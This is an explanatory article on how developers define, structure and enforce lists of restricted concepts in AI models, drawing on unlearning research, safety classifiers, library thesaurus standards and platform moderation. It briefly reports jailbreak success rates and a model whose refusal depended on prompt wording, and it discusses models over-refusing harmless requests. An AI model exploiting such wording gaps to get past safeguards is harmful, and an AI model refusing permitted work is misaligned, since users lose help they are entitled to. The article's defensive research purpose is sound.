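# How to draw and divide the concepts in large lists of AI model restrictions

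## What does it mean to restrict a concept in an AI model?

Restricting a concept in an artificial intelligence (AI) model means preventing the model, or the software around it, from supplying a chosen category of content, knowledge or activity. The category can be as broad as biological weapons or as narrow as portraits of one film star. Developers restrict concepts to prevent misuse and to meet privacy and copyright claims, and they usually restrict several, which they keep in a list. Each entry consists of a concept, its definition and an action, such as refusing a request or deleting a document from the training data.

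Most work on this problem concerns language models, which generate text, and text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts. Both get their numerical parameters, or weights, from training on very large collections of data. The weights hold no separate record for each thing the model knows. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that an administrator can find and delete a row in a database, but nobody can find and delete "Spiderman" in a model's parameters. A developer therefore has to work from a description or examples of the concept, and the quality of that description or those examples limits what the restriction can achieve.

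### Names, definitions and cases

A concept's name is a word or phrase, such as "car". Its definition states what counts as a car. Its cases are all the requests, documents or pictures that fit the definition, and many of them do not contain the name.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between a concept and a word. The researchers tried to make language models forget a set of facts about the *Challenger* disaster, the loss of an American space shuttle in 1986. A question about how long the January 1986 flight lasted before disaster struck falls under the concept, even though it doesn't contain the word "Challenger". A question about the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench, contains the word but has nothing to do with the shuttle. When the researchers used an older training set in which "Challenger" appeared only among the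 things to forget, five of six methods damaged the models' handling of the word itself, and the edited models could no longer correctly say which letter in "Challenger" is the first to occur twice.

Definitions also leave borderline cases, such as the photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes that Bogen and colleagues mention. Someone who wants to restrict Spiderman in an image model has to decide whether those photographs count, because the name alone doesn't determine it.

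A small tree of concepts helps to keep these matters apart. It comes from Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, who tested methods for removing concepts from image models. "Vehicle" stands at the top. "Car" and "bus" stand under it as neighbours, and "red car" stands under "car". Let C be the set of all concepts that a model can depict, and let e be the target, the concept to remove. The erase set E contains e and everything under it in the tree. The preserve set P is everything else:

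P = C \ E

The backslash means "without". If C held only five concepts, the choice of target would divide them as follows.

| Target | Erase set E | Preserve set P |
|---|---|---|
| vehicle | vehicle, car, red car, bus | fork |
| car | car, red car | vehicle, bus, fork |
| red car | red car | vehicle, car, bus, fork |

In the middle row, "car" is the target and "vehicle" is in the preserve set. This creates a small difficulty, because the model should still draw vehicles, but many pictures of vehicles are pictures of cars.

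Let S be the set of concepts that the model actually stops supplying. A perfect restriction makes S equal to E. Concepts in E but not in S are under-restricted, and concepts in S but not in E are over-restricted. Saha and colleagues observed both problems in edited image models. A model edited to remove "car" still drew red cars, and removing "red car" spoiled pictures of red buses.

Peleg and colleagues call these errors under-forgetting and over-forgetting, and people who build classifiers call them false negatives and false positives. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could ensure Spiderman was removed by deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, but this would also delete a great deal that nobody meant to remove.

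### Where a restriction can act

A developer can restrict a concept by changing the training data, the trained weights, how the model tends to respond or the software around the model. Bogen and colleagues sort these measures by whether they aim at removal or suppression. Removal means that certain data had no influence on the weights, and the standard way to ensure this is to train a new model from scratch without that data. Suppression means that unwanted material does not appear in the outputs. Removal does not guarantee suppression, because a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still produce a recognisable Spiderman by generalising from other data. If a model's outputs never include Spiderman, its weights may still contain all the information needed to draw him.

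A **safety classifier** is a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags any that an entry in the restriction list covers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system built at Anthropic. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and can stop it midway.

Classifiers that guard a language model can be trained from written rules that list restricted and permitted categories. For chemical weapons, the restricted categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes sample requests and answers for every category. These are then translated, paraphrased and disguised, and the classifiers are trained on the result. In automated tests, the guarded system refused more than 95%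 of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

Such a classifier needs a list that defines both what is restricted and what is allowed, with examples of each. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another classifier, explains that a heading such as "cyber abuse" covers both attacks and the study of attacks, so the label alone doesn't show where the boundary is. Each of its entries therefore also includes legitimate contexts to leave alone, such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis.

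A classifier can rely more heavily on the definition of a concept. The one in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* takes the written policy as an input together with the content, so a developer can change the definition without first collecting new examples. However, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. A developer can also revise a classifier's boundary after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this and cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%.

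In **refusal training**, the developer trains the main model itself to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI does this. Every safety-related prompt in the training data belongs to a category, such as "Illicit Wrongdoing" or "Privacy", and every category has a written specification. The developers attach the specification to the prompt, have a reasoning model answer, and discard unsafe answers. They then train on the original prompt without the specification, so that the model learns to apply the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the behaviour by rewarding good answers.

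A boundary learned in this way can depend on wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two prompts asking for the same technical figures on igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered one in full and refused the other, whose wording sounded slightly more suspicious. Over-restriction has a similar cause. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models were more likely to reject harmless requests that were close in meaning to phrases they had learned to associate with refusal.

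OpenAI's later method rewards the content of the answer instead of the decision to refuse. The reward is r = h × s, where h is a helpfulness score and s is a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer (s = 0) receives no reward however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer can still get a substantial one. Entries in a list of restrictions therefore have to define which details make an answer unsafe, instead of sorting requests as the old specifications did.

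A developer can also restrict a concept by deleting material about it from the training data, which requires something that a program can match in text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents on biology topics that could be relevant to weapons. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on those topics, then checked the terms in a second round, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. They treated any document containing two or more of these terms as suspect.

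On two test collections, the blocklist caught about 98% of the target documents, but only 58% and 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. This is unsurprising, since its terms include "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly". In the strictest version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the main training collection. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and let many of them back in.

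The filtered models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on the removed topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but works poorly for tendencies such as toxic language, which don't require specific knowledge.

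Dual-use concepts, which have both harmful and legitimate applications, are hard to filter. *ConceptGuard* (2026) notes that deleting such a concept from the data also deletes its benign uses. Finer matching reduces this loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. This had the same effect on medicine as document filtering, with less damage to other abilities.

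The remaining option is to change the weights of a trained model. This is usually called unlearning for language models and concept erasure for image models. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) distinguishes unlearning particular training examples from unlearning a concept, where the goal is "no content related to X". Lists of restricted concepts mostly describe goals of the second kind, but the algorithms still work on examples.

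They need a forget set, which holds examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds examples of what it should keep. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, write the standard objective as a sum of two losses, which in simplified notation is

minimise L(forget) + L(retain)

over the weights. The first term falls as the model gets worse at the forget examples, and the second falls as it gets better at the retain examples. An algorithm that minimises the sum has no access to the definition in the entry. It has only the two collections.

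The forget set is thus a sample of the erase set, and usually a poor one. Xu and colleagues distinguish the "real" forget set, the passages that occur in the training data, from an "ideal" one that also includes every paraphrase and logical consequence of them. A model trained to forget fixed question-and-answer pairs may still answer the same questions when they are reworded. Xu and colleagues also separate requests by size. Someone can rephrase a single statement, such as a certain character being sixteen years old, thoroughly enough for a model to forget it, but nobody can list everything in a domain as large as the Harry Potter universe.

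The retain set is harder still to specify, because the model should preserve everything except the target. Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set in effect defines what the model forgets, since damage spreads to whatever it leaves out. In practice, developers use an approximation. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) combines texts close to the forgotten topic with general text such as Wikipedia articles. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) similarly divides the retain set into an adjacent part, which is more sensitive to the edit, and a remote part. For the target "car", buses and trucks are adjacent and forks are remote.

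The choice of training examples can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Peleg and colleagues tested a common method on the *Challenger* facts, first with the older training set and then with their own, which includes neighbours at graded distances from the target. With the older set, the model still gave away 16% of the target facts under at least one wording of the question, and it answered only 24% of the questions about knowledge it was meant to keep. With the new set, it gave away 4% of the target facts and answered 45% of the questions about knowledge it was meant to keep, compared with 51% before editing.

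Concept erasure in image models adds a third ingredient, a replacement. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, describe a widely used form of it. A matrix W inside the model turns the numerical representation of a prompt into signals that steer the picture. The editor looks for a change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)T − WA‖² + ‖ΔK‖²

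where T holds the targets, A their replacements and K the concepts to keep. The first term makes a celebrity's name produce what "a person" used to produce. The second term keeps the change from affecting K. Its protection extends only to the concepts in K and to combinations of their representations, so a bus that nobody thought to include may change along with the car.

Developers are drawn to editing a model's weights because this is meant to remove an ability, while refusal training only hides it. *ConceptGuard* is cautious about whether editing does this, since tests have shown that some current methods may only hide the knowledge too.

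### Why lists grow long, and what their authors must decide

Lists of restrictions grow long partly because of policy. A company that forbids "illicit wrongdoing" soon needs separate rules for drugs, weapons and fraud, because the harmful details differ. Legal claims also lengthen the lists. The European Union's data protection regulation gives individuals a right to have companies delete their personal data. Researchers often read it as covering trained models, although Bogen and colleagues stress that this reading is still disputed. Deletion requests, like copyright complaints, arrive one at a time, so Wu and colleagues tested removing 100 celebrities in succession from one image model.

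Lists also grow as models gain new capabilities, because a restriction that would be pointless for a weaker model can become necessary for a stronger one. O'Brien and colleagues note that in 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their precautions for new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

Whoever writes the list then has to make several choices, most of which the vehicle tree illustrates. One is breadth, also called granularity, such as whether to use a single entry for "vehicle" or separate entries for cars, buses and trucks. If the list contains both broad and narrow entries, the writer must decide whether to record the hierarchy, so that a rule for "vehicle" also applies to "car" unless there is an exception. Entries can also overlap without either containing the other. "Car" and "red object" both cover a red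 car, so if one calls for a refusal and the other for a warning, the list needs a rule for which action takes priority. The writer must also specify whether an entry covers borderline cases such as a toy car or a car in a museum.

The order in which restrictions are applied matters mainly for weight edits, because each edit changes the weights that the next one starts from. Removing "car" and then "bus" may therefore produce a different model than removing both at once. Order matters less for classifiers, because adding a second one leaves the first unchanged.

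## What should an entry in a list of restricted concepts contain?

Librarians have long written lists in which every item needs a clear meaning and a known relation to the others. A **controlled vocabulary** is a fixed set of terms, each standing for one concept, that indexers attach to documents so that readers can find them. A thesaurus is a controlled vocabulary that also records synonyms and links between concepts. The main reference in the United States is ANSI/NISO Z39.19, the National Information Standards Organization's *Guidelines for the Construction, Format, and Management of Monolingual Controlled Vocabularies* (NISO, 2005). The International Organization for Standardization covers thesauri in the first part of ISO 25964 (ISO, 2011). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a data format that lets programs read and exchange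 vocabularies.

These standards serve retrieval, where a wrong inclusion does little harm because a reader can skip an irrelevant document. In a restriction list, the same mistake causes over-restriction. A reader might accept search results as imprecise as those of O'Brien and colleagues' biology blocklist, but a filter would delete the irrelevant documents. Library users also want the system to understand them, while some users of a restricted model try to disguise what they are asking for. Only some rules of vocabulary design therefore apply to restriction lists unchanged.

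### Names and scope notes

In SKOS, a concept has at most one preferred label in each language and any number of alternative labels. W3C's *SKOS Primer* describes using alternative labels for synonyms, near-synonyms and abbreviations. A concept can also have hidden labels, which are searchable but not displayed and are useful for misspellings. In an example from W3C's *SKOS Reference*, the concept "animals" has the alternative label "fauna" and the hidden label "aminals".

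In a restriction list, labels like these serve as blocklist strings and as wordings for test requests. Near-synonyms need more care here than in a library, because each one widens what the blocklist catches.

Designers sometimes list narrower concepts as synonyms, for example by giving "rocks" the alternative labels "basalt", "granite" and "slate". W3C advises against this practice, known as upward posting, and recommends a separate narrower concept for each rock. This advice also suits lists of AI restrictions, because a developer who records slate only as another name for rocks has no entry to change if slate later needs an exemption or a different action.

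Homographs are words with the same spelling but different meanings, such as "Challenger", which names both a space shuttle and part of an ocean trench. In a conference presentation on ISO 25964, Lindenthal (2013) explains that the usual remedy is to add a short qualifier in parentheses, often a broader concept, as in "Challenger (spacecraft)". Lindenthal warns that editors who invent their own qualifiers can unknowingly enter the same concept twice under slightly different names, and suggests choosing qualifiers from a fixed list.

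A qualifier separates two meanings but doesn't set the limits of either, so an entry also needs a scope note. W3C's example note limits "microwave frequencies" to those between 1 and 300 gigahertz. ISO doesn't require scope notes, but Lindenthal considers a note or definition crucial for almost every concept. Without one, "milk" could mean the secretion of a gland or a dairy product.

Lindenthal also points out that scope notes can't replace qualifiers, because software usually ignores scope notes. This is less of a problem for AI model restrictions when a classifier reads the written policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard does.

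SKOS has further fields for definitions, examples and changes. In one of W3C's sample change notes, an editor moves "tomato" from "fruits" to "vegetables". This kind of move affects where library readers find material on tomatoes. In a restriction list, it could also change which action applies, because the entry would inherit any rule for vegetables.

### Kinds, parts and instances

The ISO standard places one concept beneath another when the first concept's scope falls completely within the second's. Three relations can meet this condition. In a **kind** relation, which ISO calls generic, the narrower concept is a type of the broader one, as parrots are a type of bird. In a **part** relation, the narrower concept is part of the broader one, as Ottawa is part of Ontario. In an **instance** relation, the narrower item is a single named example of the broader concept, as Paris is an example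 of a capital city.

ISO uses the **all-and-some test** to check whether one concept is a kind of another. Some birds are parrots and all parrots are birds, so "parrots" belongs under "birds". Some pets are parrots, but only some parrots are pets, so "parrots" doesn't belong under "pets". The test requires the narrower concept A to be a subset of the broader concept B (A ⊆ B).

As an exception, ISO allows a specialist thesaurus on domestic animals to list "parrots" under "pets", because the only parrots it covers are pets. The developer of a general-purpose AI model can't safely use this exception, because the model also receives questions about wild parrots, and a restriction on pets would then apply to them too.

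Kind relations are transitive, so if A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C, then A ⊆ C. Retrieval systems rely on this in a "search explosion", which extends a search for one concept to all its narrower concepts. Restrictions are passed down to narrower concepts in the same way, so the erase set in the vehicle tree is correct only if every link is a true kind relation.

Lindenthal gives an example of a faulty hierarchy that places "ice cream" under "milk", and "milk" under "excretions and secretions". Ice cream is not a kind of milk or a kind of excretion, though each step may look plausible to a busy editor. A developer who used this hierarchy to restrict pictures of bodily secretions would also restrict pictures of ice cream.

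Parts cause a similar problem. ISO advises against placing "wheels" under "bicycles", because a wheel can also belong to a car or a wheelbarrow. Under that arrangement, a restriction on bicycles would also cover the wheels of cars and wheelbarrows. ISO accepts placing a part under its whole when the part is unique to that whole, as a bowstring is to a bow. For complex machines, it recommends a separate broader concept such as "engine components", with the individual components beneath it.

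A chain of valid links can lead to a false conclusion if it mixes different relations. Montmartre is part of Paris, and Paris is an instance of a capital city, but Montmartre is not a capital city. W3C gives another example with the chain "vehicles", "cars", "wheels", where wheels are parts of cars but are not vehicles. For this reason, SKOS does not treat its "broader" link as transitive by default and provides a separate property for indirect links.

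ISO lets designers decide whether to record the type of each link, since this takes extra work. Recording it is easier to justify in a restriction list, where a program may act on the links without anyone checking the result. A cautious rule would pass a restriction down from a concept to its kinds and any instances of them, but require a separate decision for its parts. In 2013 Lindenthal wrote that machines couldn't carry out the all-and-some test but could prompt editors to confirm statements such as "all ice cream is milk". Current language models can evaluate many such statements, leaving editors to decide the disputed ones.

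A concept can also have several parents. In W3C's example, "dog" falls under both "mammals" and "domesticated animals". ISO recommends linking a concept directly to every appropriate broader concept. This matters more for restriction than for browsing, because if a list allowed only one parent, a rule attached to the other would not apply to dogs. A concept with several parents may inherit two different actions, so the list needs the same kind of priority rule as it does for overlapping entries.

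Some concepts, such as "birds" and "ornithology", are associated although neither is broader than the other. Thesauri record them as related terms, and a search explosion leaves them out. In a W3C example, a program that followed such links from one concept to the next would get from the Renaissance to cognitive science in four steps. Restrictions should not spread along these links either. Related terms are still useful in an entry because they identify subjects that the restriction could damage by accident. Those subjects belong in the retain set or among the permitted test cases.

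### Facets and compound concepts

A **facet** is a basic category such as materials, actions or purposes. ISO requires a narrower concept to belong to the same basic category as its parent. "Gold" can go under "metals" because both are materials, but "casting" can't, because it is an action. Lindenthal suggests using facets to catch mistakes. If editors record ice cream as a man-made object and maternal milk as a biological one, software can reject a hierarchical link between the two.

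With facets, a designer can either list a compound concept such as "coal mining" in advance, or list "coal" and "mining" separately and let people combine them when they search. ISO takes the second approach for a work on parrots as pets, with the indexer assigning one term for parrots and another for pets.

Suppose a restriction list has to deal with 20 agents (chemicals, for instance), 10 activities and 5 purposes. Listing every compound in advance takes

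20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 entries,

while listing the simple concepts takes

20 + 10 + 5 = 35 entries.

Adding another agent would require 50 new compounds but only one new simple concept.

However, the 35 simple concepts don't restrict anything by themselves. The developer still has to write rules for the combinations that trigger an action. One rule can cover many combinations. For example, "Any agent, with production, for any purpose except teaching" covers 20 × 1 × 4 = 80 of the 1,000. This is an efficient way to describe concepts that are harmful only in combination. But if every combination needs its own decision, the developer writes almost as many rules as there are combinations.

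Combining concepts also loses information about how they relate. For example, a program that applies a restriction to any text with the terms "schools" and "libraries" will treat school libraries and library schools alike, though a reader can easily tell them apart. Purposes are also hard to use as concepts, because people often don't mention theirs.

According to Lindenthal, the ISO standard suggests splitting a compound when it falls outside the core subject of the thesaurus, when few documents would need it, or when similar compounds would recur almost without limit. The last reason applies equally to restrictions, but the number of documents is a poor guide because a rare compound may be the most dangerous one on the list. It would make sense to write separate entries for the few compounds that need their own definition or action, and to cover the rest with rules.

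### Which concepts deserve an entry

Vocabulary designers justify a new term by its **warrant**. A term has literary warrant if it occurs often enough in the documents the vocabulary serves, and user warrant if enough people search for it. A heading without warrant can still help organise a hierarchy. Lindenthal finds such headings in the *Art & Architecture Thesaurus*, a large vocabulary for describing art and buildings. For example, "biological material" groups narrower concepts, but indexers don't assign it to anything.

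A developer could measure both forms of warrant by counting how often a concept occurs in the training data and in users' requests. These counts help the developer find synonyms and realistic test cases, but they can't be used to decide what to restrict, because they don't measure how much harm a concept could do. A restriction list therefore needs to record the harm that justifies each entry.

Designers also need to know when a list is complete enough to use. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that Nickerson and colleagues proposed in 2013 to replace ad hoc ways of building taxonomies, or classification systems. The designer first decides what the taxonomy is for, since a classification of computers by processing power will differ from one based on how people use them. The designer then alternates between examining real cases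 and reasoning about the categories, revising the taxonomy each time.

The designer can stop revising the taxonomy after examining all the cases, or a representative sample, if the last round did not add, merge or split anything. Every category must also contain at least one case, and no category may duplicate another. The designer then judges whether the taxonomy is concise, distinguishes the cases well enough, covers all of them, helps to explain them and leaves room for additions.

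Most of these conditions suit a restriction list, and they give its author a more definite check than a feeling that the list is finished. Two fit less well. Strictly requiring at least one real case would exclude harms that nobody has attempted yet, so invented cases should count too. The method also requires every case to fall into exactly one category on each dimension, but a single request can involve several activities. Kundisch and colleagues found that researchers had applied the method inconsistently and lacked guidance on evaluating the result.

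Psychology offers some evidence on how broad each entry should be. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) asked 200 students to list the attributes of objects at three levels of generality, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. People listed few attributes for "vehicle", many for "car", and only a few more for "two-door car", as Tversky and Hemenway summarise in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*. Rosch and colleagues called the middle level the **basic level**. In further experiments, people recognised objects first at this level, and children learned its names earliest.

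Rosch and colleagues explain the advantage with a measure called cue validity. The validity of an attribute x for a category y is the probability that something belongs to y, given that it has x. The total for a category is the sum over its attributes:

V(y) = Σ P(y | xᵢ)

The sum is largest for "car", because cars have many attributes in common and share relatively few of them with other vehicles. The sum for "vehicle" has few terms, because vehicles have few attributes in common. The sum for "sports car" has many terms, but each is small because sports cars share most of their attributes with other cars.

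If this also holds for restricted concepts, people who label requests should agree most easily on entries of medium breadth. But Rosch and colleagues studied familiar physical objects, and an activity such as malware development has no shape to recognise. The basic level also depends on who is categorising. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts categorised things in their own field as quickly at the narrower level as at the basic level, and used the narrower names just as often. A specialist may therefore write entries that general reviewers find hard to tell apart.

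Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, found that two models that interpret pictures also preferred basic-level names, and that their preferences reproduced the shift seen in human experts. This is useful to know when a model does the labelling, but the name that comes most easily may cover much more than the harmful part of a category.

### A worked entry

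The table below applies these ideas to an imaginary text assistant that must not give factual information about parrots.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 0417 |
| Preferred name | parrots (birds) |
| Other names | psittacines; Psittaciformes; hidden label "parots" |
| Scope note | Facts about the biology, behaviour and care of birds in the order Psittaciformes, living or extinct. Includes requests that name or describe a species without using the word "parrot". |
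| Exclusions | parrotfish; parrot tulips; the verb "to parrot"; invented parrots in fiction; urgent care for a sick or injured bird |
| Broader concept | birds (kind) |
| Narrower concepts | macaws, cockatoos, budgerigars (kinds) |
| Neighbours to preserve | toucans, mynahs, pigeons |
| Related terms | pets, speech imitation |
| Reason | the imaginary operator's policy |
| Action | decline, and offer to discuss another bird; also applies to narrower concepts |
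| Change note | added urgent care to the exclusions |

"Pets" is a related term because it fails the all-and-some test as a parent. Budgerigars are listed separately among the narrower concepts, so the developer can exempt them later. The identifier stays the same if someone renames the entry, and SKOS has a similar field called a notation. The vocabulary standards have no counterpart to the action, since a thesaurus only helps people find things.

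Different methods of restriction use different fields. A blocklist needs the names, including those of the narrower concepts. A classifier that reads a policy needs the scope note and exclusions. A developer editing a model's weights can draw the forget set from the scope note and narrower concepts, and the retain set from the exclusions, neighbours and related terms.

Test cases belong in the entry too, because they show whether the wording works:

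| Request | Expected result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How long do macaws live? | decline | a narrower concept |
| What should I feed a cockatiel? | decline | a species that the entry doesn't name |
| How do toucans use their beaks? | answer | a neighbour |
| Why do parrotfish eat coral? | answer | a shared word |
| My budgerigar is bleeding. What should I do? | answer | an exclusion |
| Which birds can imitate speech? | answer, leaving out parrots | a broader question |
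| Write a story about a pirate's talking bird. | answer | a borderline case |

The last case needs a recorded decision because reviewers might reasonably disagree about it. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty college students judged whether 540 items belonged to given categories, in two separate sessions. They agreed that a chair was furniture and a cucumber was not, but they disagreed with each other, and often with their own earlier answers, about items such as bookends. A developer can look for such cases by having several people label the same requests twice, then use the scope note to settle those with inconsistent labels.

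## How finely do platforms and AI developers divide prohibited content?

Online platforms wrote long lists of prohibited content well before AI developers needed their own. The platforms' experience shows how well a definition works when many reviewers and programs have to apply it quickly. This experience only partly applies to AI models, because a platform judges posts that people have already written, while an AI developer also influences what the model writes in reply.

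### How platforms layer their rules

Platform rules come in layers, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a well-documented example. Its public Community Standards include a rule against glorifying or supporting people and groups that Meta has designated as dangerous. Definitions and examples, some public and some internal, explain how reviewers should read the rule. Meta also keeps an unpublished list of the designated people and groups, sorted into tiers by severity. The last layer is enforcement labels, such as the "severe strikes" that Meta gave users for praising someone in the top tier. Users who collected several could lose their accounts.

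The description comes from the Oversight Board's *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"*, an opinion by the body Meta set up to review its content decisions. The opinion also reports that Meta's public policy used to include an example of a forbidden post, in which someone called a convicted American terrorist a martyr. Meta deleted the example in December 2023 but continued to instruct moderators to remove such posts, so users could no longer see a rule that still applied to them.

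Meta told the Board that it is hard to judge intent from a single post, and that any rule must work for the huge volume of content on its platforms. This favours narrow rules that reviewers can apply without context. A reviewer who sees only one post can more easily check whether it contains a certain word or a picture of a gun than judge what its author meant. Two reviewers are also more likely to reach the same decision under such rules.

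### One word with many meanings

Meta treated "shaheed", an Arabic word borrowed by many other languages, as equivalent to "martyr", and therefore as praise. It removed every post that applied the word to a person it had designated as dangerous, without the usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Extremists use the word to honour people who died committing terrorist attacks, but others use it for soldiers killed in service and victims of political violence or natural disasters. In some communities it is also a first name or surname. Meta said "shaheed" probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

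Meta began to reconsider this rule in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement, so in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice. It acknowledged that it might be removing a significant amount of speech that did not praise anyone, particularly speech by Arabic speakers. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Board delayed its answer to check whether its advice would hold up in such a crisis, and concluded that it would. The opinion is dated 26 March 2024 (MediaNama, 2024).

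The Board recommended that Meta end the blanket ban. Under its proposal, the word counts against a post about a designated person only if the post also contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has designated. Meta still removes posts that break another rule, and the exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation apply even when a signal is present. Meta had suggested six signals, including any military language. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (policy advisory opinion) reports encouraging results from the company's own initial assessment of the rule, which found that the three signals captured the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately.

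The old rule looked narrow because it concerned one word used about a limited set of people, but the word has many uses, so the rule had a broad effect. The Board's version is longer but covers less, and a reviewer can still apply it to a single post. The length or specificity of a rule's wording is therefore a poor guide to how finely it divides content.

AI developers who block individual words can make the same mistake. The qualifiers that librarians add to homographs wouldn't prevent it, because they separate a word's meanings on the list but don't show which meaning a text uses. Requiring a second piece of evidence can help, and the two-term rule in O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter was a crude form of this.

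### Catch-all categories in the European Union's database

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that each statement must specify the measure taken, such as removing a post or suspending an account, and whether the platform used automated tools. Platforms don't submit the content itself, for privacy reasons, so the category they choose is the main clue to what kind of rule a user broke.

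*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) examines the 17 categories, from which a platform must choose exactly one. Fourteen name a type of harmful or illegal content, such as self-harm or scams, and three are catch-alls. Platforms may also choose a finer subcategory, but they seldom do. A separate field records the ground for the decision. *Automated Transparency* estimates that more than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law.

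An early audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), found that five large platforms, including YouTube, Facebook and TikTok, most often chose "scope of platform service", a category for content that doesn't belong on the service. About 83% of YouTube's statements included an additional keyword, which was always "other". YouTube explained that it had not finished matching its rules to the database's terms. X gave illegal content as the ground for all its decisions.

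Ranucci and colleagues argue that the design of the list is probably part of the reason platforms choose the least informative option, the catch-all for other breaches of a platform's terms. The catch-all has its own subcategories, including nudity, age restrictions and forbidden goods, which overlap with the specific categories for protecting minors and for unsafe products. Anything a platform's terms prohibit can also be classed as a breach of those terms, so a platform that removes an advertisement for a forbidden product can truthfully choose either category, and no rule determines which takes priority.

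The researchers also had GPT-4.1 assign the categories to passages from the terms of 31 online services. The catch-all received 1,330 of the 6,225 assignments (21.4%), more than any specific category. These counts are weak evidence because the model assigned categories far too readily. When one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, only about 30% of the model's assignments to specific categories matched the researcher's labels. The overlap between the subcategories is visible in the published list, so it doesn't depend on the model's assignments.

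Another problem was that one list had to cover very different services. Unsafe products made up roughly a fifth of the specific categories that the model assigned to shopping sites, but less than half a percent for adult sites. Wikipedia's terms matched only two of the 14 specific categories. The list also has no place for rules that don't concern a harm, such as a requirement that sellers verify their identity. Ranucci and colleagues propose a second compulsory field for the kind of rule, with values such as "harm-based" or "commercial". Vocabulary designers would call this a second facet.

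AI developers can still use a catch-all entry to find harms that the list has missed. Its scope note should limit it to cases that no other entry covers, and its subcategories shouldn't repeat other entries.

### Three lists of AI hazards

AI developers and researchers have produced lists of very different lengths. Three of them illustrate the main approaches.

| List | Categories | Basis of the division | Treatment of overlap |
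|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12 | type of harm, with many categories defined by crimes | labellers decide only whether an answer breaks any rule |
| AIR 2024 | 314, in four tiers | what laws and company policies name | similar rules merged; some categories built as combinations |
| Aegis 2.0 | 12 core and 9 finer | earlier moderation lists, plus hazards that labellers reported | several labels allowed, but as few as possible |

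**AILuminate** is a set of safety tests for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks. Its predecessor, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), had 13 hazard categories and tested seven of them. MLCommons chose hazards that were widely recognised as crimes or posed especially serious risks to society or individuals. It wanted the categories to be mutually exclusive, so most came with a rule for settling conflicts. For instance, violence against oneself belonged under suicide and self-harm. Sexual crimes, even violent ones, belonged under sex-related crimes unless the victim was under 18, in which case they belonged under child sexual exploitation.

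*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which has 12 categories because elections became part of specialised advice. Five categories are physical hazards, such as violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and five are nonphysical, such as privacy and hate. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are contextual, and an organisation can switch them off if they don't suit its product. The AI Alliance notes that the list concentrates on activities that are usually illegal in most places.

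Most of the definitions concern what an answer does with a topic. An answer may describe violent crime, for example, but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The category for child sexual exploitation also forbids describing the abuse.

This version handles overlap differently from its predecessor. An answer that endorses violence against a particular race falls under both hate and violent crimes, but the people who label answers only decide whether it is unacceptable under any category. This simplifies their task but makes the scores for individual categories less accurate, because MLCommons counts each violation under the category of the test prompt. If a prompt about defamation leads a chatbot to assist with a theft, the violation counts as defamation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues list this as a limitation. MLCommons has since extended AILuminate to French and to jailbreaks, keeping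 the same 12 categories.

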